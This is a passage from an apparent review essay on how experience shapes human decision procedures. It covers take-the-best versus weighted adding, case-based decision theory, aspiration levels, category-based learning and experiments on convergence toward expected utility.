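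However, these participants did not know how valid the criteria were. The experimenters told them the correct order after 60 choices and again after 120, and the strongest shift towards take-the-best came after the first announcement. Rieskamp thinks that people learned about procedures more slowly because they had to learn the validities first. But a person could also have used take-the-best all along with the criteria in the wrong order. Her choices would have started to match the researcher's version of take-the-best once she learned the right order, although her procedure had not changed.

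A participant's purchases could settle this, because someone who uses take-the-best stops buying after the first criterion that favours one share, even if she has ranked the criteria in the wrong order. In the last third of the experiment, a third of the participants always stopped there, and the rest did so 70% of the time. To show that they had learned to stop, we would need the same figures for the first third of the experiment. Rieskamp and Otto's experiment is less open to this objection because their participants knew the validities from the beginning.

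### Children and older adults

Mata, von Helversen and Rieskamp (2010), in *Learning to Choose*, gave younger and older adults a similar task. The older adults did worse overall, especially in the environment that favoured the more demanding procedure. We would expect this if combining many criteria gets harder with age.

The same researchers found the opposite difficulty in children. In *When Easy Comes Hard* (2011), nine- and ten-year-olds had more trouble learning to use only the most valid information than learning to use all of it. Adults and children aged 11 and 12 did not have this problem. The researchers argue that ignoring irrelevant information is itself a skill, which develops late in childhood. A procedure with fewer steps is therefore not always easier to learn.

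Children's arithmetic shows how procedures change over a longer period, and some of these procedures are visible because children count on their fingers. Lieder and Griffiths describe a study by Svenson and Sjöberg (1983) that followed how children add small numbers from the first to the third grade. Counting out both numbers and then the total became more common at first, was the most common method at the start of the second grade, and then declined. Recalling the answer from memory steadily increased and eventually became the most common method. Children used several methods at every stage.

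This is strong evidence that people's mix of procedures changes over the years, but the procedures themselves also changed. Each time a child solves a sum, the answer becomes easier to remember, so recall works better for a child at eight than at six. The letting agent's rules do not improve with use in this way.

### Keeping an old routine

If people learn from results, they should also notice when a procedure stops working. Bröder and Schiffer (2006) tested this in *Adaptive flexibility and maladaptive routines in selecting fast and frugal decision strategies* with 120 people, whose data Rieskamp also reanalysed. Participants chose one of three shares using four criteria, and each piece of information they looked up reduced their gain by 4%. After 80 choices, the environment changed from noncompensatory to compensatory, or the reverse, for half of them and stayed the same for the rest.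 Half of those who faced a change received a hint about it.

Based on the first 80 choices, Rieskamp classified 79% of people in the noncompensatory environment as using take-the-best, and 58% of those in the compensatory environment as using weighted adding. The next table gives his results for the second 80 choices.

| First environment | Second environment | Used the procedure that suited the second |
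|---|---|---|
| Noncompensatory | Noncompensatory | 77% |
| Compensatory | Compensatory | 70% |
| Compensatory | Noncompensatory | 65% |
| Noncompensatory | Compensatory | 27% |

Most people who had learned to use take-the-best kept using it after it stopped being the better procedure. The 65% in the third row is only weak evidence that people in that group were more flexible. Over the whole experiment, each procedure predicted only about 40% to 55% of the group's choices, so few of them can have had a firm habit to give up. Bröder and Schiffer's own analysis, which included three more compensatory procedures, found no switch to take-the-best in this group.

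Bröder and Schiffer explain the results with two modes of thinking. When people face a new task, they work out which procedure will work best. Once they have found a good one, they apply it as a routine and stop checking its results.

Rieskamp replies that gradual learning explains both halves of the experiment. People in the compensatory environment did not work out the best procedure at the start. Take-the-best predicted more of their first 40 choices than weighted adding did, and weighted adding overtook it only later. Strategy selection learning also predicts that people will be slow to change, because in that model past successes never lose their influence.

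The model predicts that people will change even more slowly than they did. With Rieskamp's estimated parameter values, a typical person would need about 100 more choices after the experiment ended to become more likely to use weighted adding than take-the-best. He therefore tried a version with forgetting, in which an average of 7% of each expectancy fades on every trial, so a payoff loses about half its influence after ten trials. This version matched the group's slow change much better, but it did not predict individual choices any better. Once Rieskamp penalised it for its extra parameter, it was the better model for only 30 of the 120 people.

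The group's choices moved slowly away from take-the-best after the change, which seems to favour learning over routine. But the group's average use of take-the-best can also decline gradually when individuals change suddenly at different times, for example if one person drops her routine after 20 trials, another after 50, and a third never does.

Giving each person a single label for all 80 choices can also hide a change in procedure. Someone who discovers the better procedure after 50 choices and uses it for the last 30 will probably still count as a user of the old one. Some of the 73% who seemed stuck may have been in the middle of changing.

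### Choosing a procedure for each problem

In these experiments, every problem in a given phase favoured the same procedure, so people only had to learn which one worked best on average. Lieder and Griffiths's rival model, which uses the features of a problem to predict how well each procedure will do, has no advantage there. On Rieskamp and Otto's data, its predictions of how often people's choices agreed with take-the-best were typically off by about 7 percentage points, compared with 4 for strategy selection learning.

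The models' predictions differ when the problems vary. In an experiment by Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), people chose between gambles in four kinds of problem, mixed in random order. Some problems had a 15-second time limit, and some had one outcome that was much more likely than the others. The gambles' payoffs were hidden until participants clicked on them. When time was short or one outcome was much more likely, people spent more of their time looking at the payoffs for the most likely outcome. They received no feedback, so they must have had this flexibility before the experiment.

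Lieder and Griffiths's experiment tested whether people can learn to choose the sorting method that suits a list of numbers. After practising merge sort and another method, 100 people chose merge sort for 82% of the long lists in nearly reverse order, where it was faster. They chose it for 30% of the long lists that were nearly sorted and 27% of the short ones. Of the participants, 83% chose merge sort more often where it was better than where it was worse.

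Another of their experiments applied the same idea to take-the-best and weighted adding. A hundred people each played a banker and decided 100 times which of two companies should get a loan. Six criteria had validities between 83% and 95%, and another six between 51% and 63%. Each problem showed three to six of these criteria, and the two procedures always favored different companies. People were rewarded for choosing as take-the-best would in half the problems and as weighted adding would in the other half.

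People's answers matched those of the procedure that suited the problem 76% of the time, rising from 70% in the first ten problems to 80% in the last ten. Learning by average success predicts about 50%, so it cannot explain this result if people have only these two procedures.

Lieder and Griffiths warn that people may have used a single procedure that works on both kinds of problem. An obvious candidate is combining the odds that each criterion is right. When a criterion with a validity of 90% favors one option and two with validities of 60% and 57% favor another, weighted adding chooses the option favored by the two. But if errors are independent, the odds are 9 to 1 for the single criterion and only 2 to 1 for the other two together, so someone who combines the odds chooses the option favored by the 90% criterion.

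On the problems that rewarded take-the-best, exactly one criterion came from the reliable six. The weakest of the six, at 83%, has odds of 4.9 to 1, while the five best unreliable ones together reach only 4.7 to 1. Combining the odds therefore gives the rewarded answer on all of these problems. It also does so on many of the other problems. For example, when criteria of 87% and 85% oppose one of 90%, the odds are 38 to 9 in favour of the pair.

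This procedure would make some mistakes. If criteria of 53% and 51% oppose one of 63%, the odds favour the 63% criterion's answer, but the experiment rewarded the other one. The participants made mistakes too, getting 73% of their first problems right. All their improvement came on the problems that rewarded take-the-best, as we would expect if they gradually learned to trust the reliable criteria more. The sorting experiment is better evidence that people choose between procedures, because its participants explicitly picked one of two methods they had practised.

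### Learning how much to think

People can also learn whether a problem deserves any thought. Lieder and Griffiths gave 100 people three four-minute blocks to earn as many points as they could from gambles. The best policy was to pick at random when every prize was large and to skip all other problems, because thinking used time that could be spent on later problems with large prizes. People looked at payoffs in 37% of problems in the first block and 19% in the last. They also came to earn more points per second, and no fewer per decision.

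Bored participants would also have looked at fewer payoffs, so the next experiment rewarded people for thinking more. For the first five minutes, it offered both high-stakes and low-stakes gambles, and the low-stakes ones were not worth much thought. Then the high-stakes gambles disappeared, and most of the remaining problems offered only losses, so the low-stakes gambles became the only chance to win anything. Lieder and Griffiths recruited 201 people and excluded 57 who failed an attention check.

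| After the high-stakes gambles disappeared | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes problems in which people looked at any payoffs | 49% | 59% |
| Payoffs looked at per low-stakes problem | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Payoffs looked at per problem with only losses | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Neither boredom nor a general slowdown explains why people thought more where it could help and less where it could not. Their losses also fell, from 2.0 to 1.2 points per second, but most of this fall probably occurred because people who slowed down met fewer problems with only losses per minute. Participants lost about 14 points on each of these problems and could not skip them. Lieder and Griffiths attribute the fall to better decisions, but the average gain on low-stakes problems rose by only half a point. The number of payoffs people looked at is therefore better evidence of learning than their earnings.

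### How close do people come to the best procedure?

In *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022) recorded how 2,368 people searched for information. Each person saw 20 problems, each with six gambles and four possible outcomes. The outcomes' probabilities were visible, but the 24 payoffs were hidden, and people usually had to pay a fee to uncover each one. The researchers varied the fee, the size of the stakes and how unequal the probabilities were, which gave 50 environments with about 47 people in each.

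They then computed the best way to search in each environment. At every point, the decision-maker can uncover another payoff or stop and take the gamble that looks best. Suppose the best gamble seems to be worth 5 points and a second seems to be worth 4, but one more click will show that the second is worth either 0 or 8, with equal probability. If it is worth 8, she switches and gains 3. Otherwise she keeps the first gamble and gains nothing. The click is worth 1.5 points on average, so she should click only if the fee is lower than that.

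A full solution also has to account for the later clicks that each click might make worthwhile. There are too many possible sequences to check, so Krueger and colleagues used a learning algorithm that estimates the value of a click. Its estimate lies between the click's value if it were the last one and the value of knowing everything.

The researchers grouped similar patterns of clicks and found four main procedures in the computed solutions. Two were take-the-best, which compares all the gambles on the most likely outcome, and weighted adding, which uncovers nearly everything. The other two were new:

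- One looks only at the most likely outcome, like take-the-best, but stops as soon as it finds a payoff that is high enough.
- The other starts in the same way, then checks the second most likely outcome for the most promising gambles.

People used all four procedures, mostly in the same conditions as the computed solution. They used take-the-best more when one outcome was much more likely than the rest, and they stopped at the first good payoff more often when clicks cost more. They rarely uncovered everything unless clicks were free. They also used a fifth procedure, picking a gamble without looking at anything, which the computed solution never used.

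On average, people earned 57.1% as many points as the computed solution. Krueger and colleagues divide the gap into four parts:

| Reason for earning less | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Using a worse procedure for the problem | 63.0% |
| Acting as if clicks cost more than the fee | 23.0% |
| Carrying out the right procedure badly | 7.2% |
| Not taking the best gamble, given what they had seen | 6.8% |

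More than half of the first part (37.2% of the whole gap) came from problems in which people picked at random when they should have looked at something. Some of these people may not have been trying.

The second part is open to interpretation. People uncovered 3.8 fewer payoffs per problem than the computed solution. If moving the mouse and reading numbers takes effort, this could be the right amount of searching, even though it lost them points. The abstract of the 2022 preprint, the source of all these figures, stated that people tend to collect too little information. The abstract of the final version, *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), omits this claim. It still concludes that people generally make good use of their limited resources but do not always fully exploit the structure of the environment.

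Each person saw only one environment, so this study shows that people in different environments search differently, but not that anyone changed procedure or that experience within the experiment produced the match.

### One process with different settings

All these researchers describe people as switching between distinct procedures. In *Evidence accumulation in decision making*, Lee and Cummins (2004) propose instead that people use a single process and change only how much evidence they require before deciding.

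Suppose a letting agent examines criteria in order of validity, keeps track of the odds, and stops when the odds reach a threshold. Flat X is near a station, a criterion with a validity of 90%. Flat Y has a balcony and a lift, each with a validity of 80%.

| Criteria examined | Odds |
|---|---|
| Station | 9 to 1 for X |
| Station, balcony | 9 to 4 for X |
| Station, balcony, lift | 16 to 9 for Y |

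With a threshold of 5 to 1, he stops after comparing the station and picks X, as take-the-best would. With a threshold of 20 to 1, he never has enough evidence to stop early, so he uses all three criteria and picks Y, as weighted adding would. If experience lowers his threshold from 20 to 5, an observer who knows only the two standard procedures will think he has switched from one to the other.

Lee and Cummins trained people with feedback and then gave them problems on which take-the-best and a procedure that uses all the evidence disagreed. Each person was fairly consistent, but some people's choices matched take-the-best and others' matched the rival procedure. A model that gave each person their own threshold described these differences, and it did best on a statistical criterion that penalises complicated models. This shows that one process can cover both kinds of people, but not that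 a person's threshold changes with experience.

The computed solution in Krueger and colleagues' study is also a single process, since at every step it makes another click only if that click is worth the fee. When the fee or the probabilities change, its clicks look like a different procedure. The four procedures are names for clusters of its behaviour, so finding the same clusters in people does not show that people store four separate procedures.

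Other single-process accounts change the weights of the criteria instead of the threshold. Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics from Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, trained a neural network on many problems in which it had to learn which of two options was better, and penalised complicated solutions. What the network did depended on what it knew about the criteria:

- If it knew their order of importance, it relied on a single criterion.
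- If it knew only whether a high value on each was good or bad, it weighted them all equally.
- If it knew neither, it learned separate weights and combined them.

In three experiments, people who received the same kinds of information behaved similarly. An apparent change of procedure can therefore come from being told something about the criteria, without a long history of success and failure. This would also fit the experiment by Newell and colleagues, where the largest shift came after people were told the order of the criteria.

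A network like this depends on the problems its designers train it on. In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning and decision making*, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) used a language model to generate problems that resemble those of everyday life, then trained a model called ERMI (ecologically rational meta-learned inference) on them. Across 15 experiments on learning and decision-making, ERMI predicted people's responses better than several established models. The researchers take this as a sign that people are adapted to the problems they usually meet. However, language models learn from text that people wrote, so the generated problems may reflect people's beliefs about the world as well as the world itself. And since a network can match people's choices without taking the same steps, we cannot tell from ERMI's success whether people have a repertoire.

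### What could separate the accounts?

Choices alone are poor evidence of which procedure someone uses, because a rule with a threshold or a set of weights can produce the same choices as either standard procedure. Recording when people stop searching helps to tell the procedures apart. Suppose both flats are near a station, but only X has a balcony, which makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of X. A letting agent with a threshold of 5 to 1 goes on to check the lift, although he would have stopped at the first criterion if only X had been near a station. Someone who uses take-the-best stops at the first criterion that favours one flat, whether it is strong or weak. Someone who switches at random between take-the-best and weighted adding sometimes stops early, but does so as often after a weak criterion as after a strong one.

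This test does not distinguish the threshold account from Lieder and Griffiths's model, because that model selects a procedure partly by the validity of the best criterion that separates the options. An agent that follows the model could learn to use take-the-best when that criterion is strong and weighted adding when it is weak. The two accounts then differ only on longer lists of criteria. A person with a threshold may stop after the third of six criteria because the odds have just reached it. A person who has only take-the-best and weighted adding should not stop there unless the third criterion is the first that separates the options, or the remaining criteria can no longer change the answer.

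But a repertoire of decision procedures can explain any pattern of search if researchers may add procedures after the fact, such as one that stops after three criteria because somebody stopped there. They have to specify the procedures before they look at the data, just as someone who proposes a threshold has to specify when it should move.

If a person's threshold falls a little after each success, she should pass through intermediate amounts of search, whereas if she switches between two procedures, she should skip them. Group averages can't show this difference, so researchers need a record of each person's searches in order. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (2024) gets such records from a task in which participants plan a spider's route through a maze and pay a fee for each click that reveals the reward or loss at one point. Similar records from people whose environment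 changes halfway, as in Bröder and Schiffer's experiment, would show whether each person changed gradually or abruptly.

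## Does experience bring choices closer to expected utility?

As a person's decision procedure changes with practice, her choices may get closer to expected utility in either of two senses. They might come to fit *some* utility function, which requires only a kind of consistency, or they might become the best choices available, given the real probabilities and what she cares about. A person who is consistently wrong about the odds achieves the first but not the second.

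### Judging acts by similar cases

Expected utility theory asks the agent to consider everything that might happen. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* gives the example of a couple hiring a nanny. A candidate might be negligent, dishonest, untidy or likely to leave at short notice. With three candidates and four such yes-or-no qualities, there are already 4,096 possible states of the world. The couple would need a probability for each, but in practice they ask for references instead.

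Case-based decision theory, which Gilboa and Schmeidler first published in 1995, formalises this. A *case* consists of a past problem q, the act a that somebody chose, and the result r. When the agent faces a new problem p, she gives each act the score

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r),

where the sum covers every case she remembers in which somebody chose a. The number s(p, q), between 0 and 1, measures how similar the old problem is to the new one, and u(r) is the utility of the result. She takes the act with the highest score. An act that she has never seen anyone try scores 0.

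Zero is therefore the agent's aspiration level, so results above it count in favour of an act and those below it count against it. Suppose a tenant choosing between the city centre and the suburbs remembers three cases.

| Case | Area | Similarity | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her student flat | Centre | 0.4 | 5 |
| Her last flat | Centre | 0.9 | 3 |
| A friend's flat | Suburbs | 0.5 | 6 |

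If her aspiration level is 0, the centre scores 0.4 × 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 and the suburbs score 3, so she stays in the centre. If it is 4, we subtract 4 from each satisfaction. The centre then scores −0.5 and the suburbs score 1, so she moves.

In expected utility theory, subtracting 4 from every utility would not change the choice. The probabilities for each act add up to 1, so every act would lose 4. Here the similarities add up to 1.3 for the centre and 0.5 for the suburbs, so the centre loses 5.2 and the suburbs lose 2.

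The theories also describe learning differently. An expected utility maximiser learns by crossing possibilities off a complete list, while a case-based agent starts with nothing and adds cases. Gilboa and Schmeidler regard the theories as complementary. They think expected utility suits problems with known probabilities or an obvious list of possibilities, and case-based reasoning suits unfamiliar problems, such as whether to get married.

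### When a moving aspiration level finds the best act

Because the score is a sum, an act can score higher just because the agent has chosen it often. If all the cases are equally similar, and act a has yielded 1 on each of ten occasions and act b has yielded 4 on each of two, then a scores 10 and b scores 8 when the aspiration level is 0. When the aspiration level is 2, a scores −10 and b scores 4.

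Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1996 result, which came up earlier with satisficing, describes an agent who faces the same problem over and over. Each act's payoffs come from a fixed probability distribution that she doesn't know. Before each choice, she adjusts her aspiration level H:

new H = α × old H + (1 − α) × best average payoff of any act so far,

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose a always pays 1, b always pays 4, α is one-half, and she happens to try a first.

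- If H starts at 0, it rises to 0.5 after her first choice. Act a then scores 0.5 and the untried b scores 0, so she stays with a. H gets ever closer to 1 but never exceeds it, so she never tries b.
- If H starts at 10, it falls to 5.5. Act a now scores −4.5, so she tries b. H falls to 4.75, which gives a a score of −3.75 and b a score of −0.75. She takes b from then on, while H gets closer and closer to 4.

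The first agent would stop always choosing act a if something occasionally raised her aspiration level, H. If H were 1.5, a would have a negative score and she would try b.

Payoffs that vary by chance make a high starting level less reliable, because a run of bad luck can make the best act look worse than it is. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that for any probability below 100%, a high enough starting level makes the agent's share of best choices tend to 100% with at least that probability. The level needed depends on the payoffs, so no single level is enough for every problem. Raising H occasionally works better, because if the increases never stop but become rare enough, the share tends to 100% with probability 1, wherever H starts.

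An agent who compares average payoffs may settle on the worse act. Suppose one act pays 0 or 10 with equal probability and another always pays 4. If the first act pays 0 on its first trial, its average is below 4 and she may never try it again, although its expected payoff is 5. If she instead sums the differences between each act's payoffs and a high aspiration level, disappointments accumulate for whichever act she uses most, and she returns to the others.

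The best act here is the one with the highest expected utility, so in the long run this agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser who knows the true probabilities, although she never estimates a probability. But the result requires the same problem, with the same payoff distributions, to recur indefinitely. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that expected utility theory was already most plausible in this setting.

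### Short memories

More experience doesn't help an agent who forgets it. Perepelitsa (2019), in *RPS(1) preferences*, models someone who already knows the expected utilities of two lotteries but also reacts to her latest payoff. The strength of her inclination towards lottery a is

S(a) = expected utility of a + utility of the last payoff, if it came from a,

and she chooses a with probability S(a) / (S(a) + S(b)). Perepelitsa defines her as preferring whichever lottery she chooses more often in the long run.

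Suppose her utility is the amount of money, and she can either have 100 for certain or toss a coin for 200 or nothing. Both are worth 100 on average, so an expected utility maximiser would be indifferent. If she has just taken the sure 100, its strength is 200 and the coin toss's is 100, so she repeats her choice with probability 2/3. If she has just tossed the coin, she tosses it again with probability 3/4 after winning and 1/2 after losing, or 5/8 on average. In the long run she takes the sure amount 53% of the time.

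Her preferences can violate the independence axiom in the same way as people's choices in the Allais paradox. If we reduce the sure amount to 92, she still chooses it over the coin toss 50.3% of the time. But if we mix both options with an 80% chance of nothing, she chooses the resulting 20% chance of 92 over a 10% chance of 200 only 49.5% of the time. Perepelitsa shows that her preferences can also be intransitive.

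These violations disappear if she remembers enough rounds. In an extended model, she adds the average of each lottery's payoffs over the last k rounds. As k grows, these averages approach the expected utilities, so she chooses the lottery with the higher expected utility more often.

This result is weaker than Gilboa and Schmeidler's. Even with an endless memory, an agent would choose a lottery worth 100 over one worth 92 only 52% of the time. The model also assumes that she knew the expected utilities from the start. In Perepelitsa (2019), *A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory*, her initial inclinations can be anything, and they never fade. If she starts with a bias of 30 towards a lottery worth 60 and no bias towards one worth 80, the strengths settle at 90 and 80, and she keeps choosing the worse lottery more often. The long-memory limit agrees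 with expected utility if the initial biases are equal or proportional to what the lotteries are worth.

### Learning about categories

Even an agent who remembers everything can choose badly if she groups her experiences poorly. *Learning to Choose with Categories* (Jehiel and Satpathy, 2026) describes Alice, who has moved to Paris and wants to learn which wines she likes. There are too many to remember one by one, so she keeps one value for Bordeaux and one for Chianti. After each bottle, she updates the value of its category, so that apart from her first impression, each value is the average of how much she liked the bottles she has ordered from that category. She usually orders from the category with the higher value but sometimes tries the other.

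Her choices determine which bottles go into each average. Suppose a third of restaurants serve only Bordeaux, a third serve only Chianti, and a third serve both. The restaurants that serve only one wine choose it well, so it is worth 10 to her. In the restaurants that serve both, the Bordeaux is worth 6 and the Chianti 4.

If she always orders Bordeaux in the mixed restaurants, her Bordeaux average is (10 + 6)/2 = 8. She then drinks Chianti only at specialists, so its average is 10 and it looks better. But if she switches to Chianti, its average falls to 7 and Bordeaux's rises to 10. If she responds strongly to differences in value, she ends up nearly indifferent, with both averages at about 8.4. She then orders Bordeaux about 65% of the time in mixed restaurants and loses 2 points whenever she orders Chianti there.

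Now suppose that the specialists are bad and their wine is worth only 2. If she favours Bordeaux in mixed restaurants, Bordeaux averages 4 and Chianti averages 2, which confirms her ranking. If she favours Chianti there, Chianti averages 3 and Bordeaux averages 2, which confirms the opposite ranking. Both rankings are stable, and her first few bottles may decide which one she ends up with. If she settles on Chianti, she will keep ordering the worse wine for life, because her experience will seem to support that choice.

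Jehiel and Satpathy show that with three or more categories, the values can also cycle forever, even though the wines never change and each new bottle has less and less effect.

Someone who knew the wines could avoid Alice's losses with the same two categories, by ranking Bordeaux above Chianti and getting the better wine every time both were available. Alice would learn correctly if she kept a separate value for each wine, if every restaurant served both categories, or if all the wines in a category were equally good. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent avoids the problem because she scores each act separately and always has the same acts available.

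### The same lotteries five times

In these models, people learn from payoffs. *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) tested whether people's choices become more consistent when they see no payoffs. At universities in Scotland and Germany, 308 participants chose from 15 menus of two, three or four lotteries, and saw each menu five times. The menus appeared in the same order in the first and last rounds and in random order in between. At the end, the researchers picked one choice at random and played out its lottery for money. Participants could also decline to choose, but if that menu was picked, they had to choose then and pay a fee of 0.50.

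These are four of the seven lotteries, with prizes in pounds or euros:

| Lottery | Chance of 0 | Other prizes |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10% | 60% chance of 10, 30% chance of 20 |
| D | 15% | 50% chance of 10, 35% chance of 20 |
| B1 | 25% | 30% chance of 10, 45% chance of 20 |
| B2 | 25% | 40% chance of 9, 35% chance of 24 |

All four lotteries pay 12 on average. If we set the utility of winning nothing to 0, an expected utility maximiser's choices between A1, D and B1 all depend on whether she values 20 more than twice as much as 10. If she doesn't, she should choose A1 over D, D over B1 and A1 over B1. If she does, she should make the opposite choice each time. Lottery C1 gives a 50% chance of playing B1 and otherwise nothing, and C2 does the same with B2. By the independence axiom, anyone who prefers B1 to B2 should also prefer C1 to C2.

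| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| A single ranking fits all 15 choices | 34% | 57.5% |
| Expected utility fits all 15 choices | 24% | 40% |
| Violates contraction consistency | 62% | 33% |
| Violates transitivity | 25% | 12% |
| Has an inconsistent attitude to risk | 36% | 26% |
| Violates independence | 32% | 25% |
| Average time per choice | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

The first two shares both rose by about two-thirds, a large increase given that people had learned nothing new about the lotteries. Carelessness doesn't explain why the later choices were faster, because it would have made people less consistent.

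However, most of the improvement seems to be in consistency rather than in anything specific to expected utility. In the first round, a single ranking fitted the choices of 106 people, and expected utility fitted the choices of 74 of them (70%). In the last round, a single ranking fitted 177 people's choices, and expected utility fitted 123 of those (69%). If experience had also taught people to meet the extra conditions that expected utility imposes, we would expect this share to rise. Violations of independence, the axiom that most rival theories reject, fell by only seven percentage points, which could be chance (p = 0.06).

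Practice did not make people more willing to compare difficult lotteries. In every round, 15% or 16% of participants declined to choose at least once. They declined most often when the options were C1 and C2, which have awkward probabilities such as 62.5%. Twenty people declined to choose between these two all five times.

Some of the inconsistency between rounds may not be a mistake. Someone who is indifferent between two lotteries can choose one in one round and the other in the next. When Dohmen and Gerasimou allowed for this, a single ranking with ties fitted all 75 choices for 26% of participants, and expected utility fitted all 75 for 17%. Over half of the 26% would have looked inconsistent if ties had not been allowed.

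People who became consistent by the last round also scored slightly higher on a 16-question reasoning test than people who never became consistent, with about ten correct answers compared with nine. Dohmen and Gerasimou describe this part of their analysis as exploratory.

### Does feedback help?

Dohmen and Gerasimou compare their results with three earlier experiments, which disagree about whether people can learn by thought alone.

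In 2006, Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker gave 52 students repeated pairs of choices based on the Allais paradox. Half of the students played out their chosen lottery after every decision, and the other half saw no results. Over 15 rounds, choices tended to converge to expected utility in the group with feedback but not in the group without it.

John Hey (2001) showed 53 people the same 100 pairs of lotteries in five sessions, at least two days apart, and found no evidence that they became more rational. Michael Birnbaum and Ulrich Schmidt (2015) showed 54 students the same 20 pairs four times. Although the students received no feedback, their violations of independence and of two related conditions fell significantly.

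The results may differ partly because van de Kuilen and Wakker changed the lotteries in every round, while Dohmen and Gerasimou repeated them. Participants who see the same menu again can remember what they chose, notice that it conflicts with another choice, and correct it. Dohmen and Gerasimou's participants may therefore have learned what they think of seven lotteries without learning a principle they could apply to new ones. Hey's participants also saw the same pairs again, but probably remembered less after several days. The difference could also be partly luck, since van de Kuilen and Wakker had only 26 people in each group. An experiment that gave people new lotteries after five rounds of practice would show whether their consistency carried over.

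### Learning from samples

People in van de Kuilen and Wakker's experiment received feedback in addition to a description of the lotteries. People who have to learn the probabilities from experience face a different problem. In 2004, the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues gave some students written descriptions of pairs of gambles. Other students got no descriptions but had two buttons, each of which drew a sample payoff from one gamble. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before choosing.

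| Choice | Took the chance of 4: description | Took the chance of 4: sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4, or 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% |

These are Kahneman and Tversky's gambles with payoffs a thousand times smaller. The students who read descriptions showed the same Allais pattern as Kahneman and Tversky's participants, with more of them taking the chance of 4 in the second row. Those who sampled showed the opposite pattern, so experience reversed the violation of expected utility rather than removing it.

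The students who sampled chose as if they gave too little weight to rare events, such as the 20% chance of getting nothing in the first row. Small samples explain some of this. The students typically drew about 15 payoffs, seven or eight from each gamble. In seven draws, a payoff with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of not appearing. A student who has never seen a gamble pay nothing may be maximising expected utility using the probabilities in her sample, even if her choices look wrong to someone who knows the real probabilities.

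More draws would solve that problem, but not for someone with a short memory. Perepelitsa mentions people who rush to buy flood insurance after a historic flood and cancel it a few years later. If there is a 1% chance of a flood each year and someone remembers only the last ten years, she will remember no flood about 90% of the time, so she may never learn to insure her house even if she lives by the river all her life.

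### Do people discover their preferences or acquire them?

In 1996, the economist Charles Plott proposed that people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback before their choices reveal them. Under this *discovered preference hypothesis*, early violations of expected utility are mistakes, and researchers should focus mostly on people's later choices.

In 2003, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden described a rival explanation, the *shaping hypothesis*, which says that people in repeated markets adjust what they are willing to pay towards the prices they have already seen. Their bids may settle down because they are following those prices, not because they have learned what the good is worth to them.

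Both hypotheses predict that people become more consistent, so the rise in consistency in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment doesn't favour either. When someone had chosen differently from the same pair in the first and last rounds, Dohmen and Gerasimou also asked which lottery they now preferred, without telling them which they had chosen first. In 71% of these cases people preferred the lottery they had chosen last, in 25.5% they preferred the one they had chosen first, and in the rest they answered "I don't know". Dohmen and Gerasimou take this as a sign that people had learned their preferences. But we would expect the same answers if making the choices had shaped those preferences, or if people remembered the last round better.

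To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers need to give people different experiences. Suppose two similar groups repeatedly bid for the same lottery ticket, and the experimenter arranges for early prices to be around 4 in one group and 8 in the other. The groups should end up bidding similar amounts if people are discovering what the ticket is worth to them, but the second group should keep bidding more if prices shape their preferences.

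Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent finds the best act whatever happened to her early on, as long as her aspirations keep rising now and then. But Alice may settle on Bordeaux or Chianti depending on her first bottles, even though how much she enjoys each bottle never changes. The learning models therefore show that history can matter even when tastes are fixed. If two groups with different histories choose differently, their experience may have changed their tastes, or it may only have taught them different things about the options.

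### Consistent choices without calculation

Alice's case also shows that consistent choices are not necessarily the ones a person would enjoy most. Once she has settled on Chianti, a ranking that puts Chianti above Bordeaux fits nearly all her orders, even though she would enjoy the Bordeaux more in every restaurant that serves both.

We have already seen that people can fit expected utility without calculating it. To see how easily this could happen in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment, consider two imaginary participants. The first takes the square root of each prize, multiplies it by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the lottery with the highest total. The second uses a lexicographic rule:

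1. Take the lottery with the smallest chance of paying nothing.
2. If there is a tie, take the one whose smallest prize above zero is larger.

The second person never multiplies anything and never looks at the top prize, but both people make the same choice from all 15 menus. They take A1 whenever it is available, D from the menus where it is the best lottery left, B1 over B2, and C1 over C2. Dohmen and Gerasimou's tests would classify both as expected utility maximisers.

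Someone who started the experiment by weighing up the lotteries differently each time could therefore join the 40% by adopting this rule. She would also get faster, as the participants did. They averaged 8.1 seconds in the last round, which leaves little time to calculate expected utilities for up to four lotteries, although they may also have remembered their earlier decisions.

An experimenter could tell the two people apart by offering them a new menu. Suppose one lottery has a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays 10, and another has an 11% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pays 24. The person with the rule takes the first, and the person who calculates takes the second.
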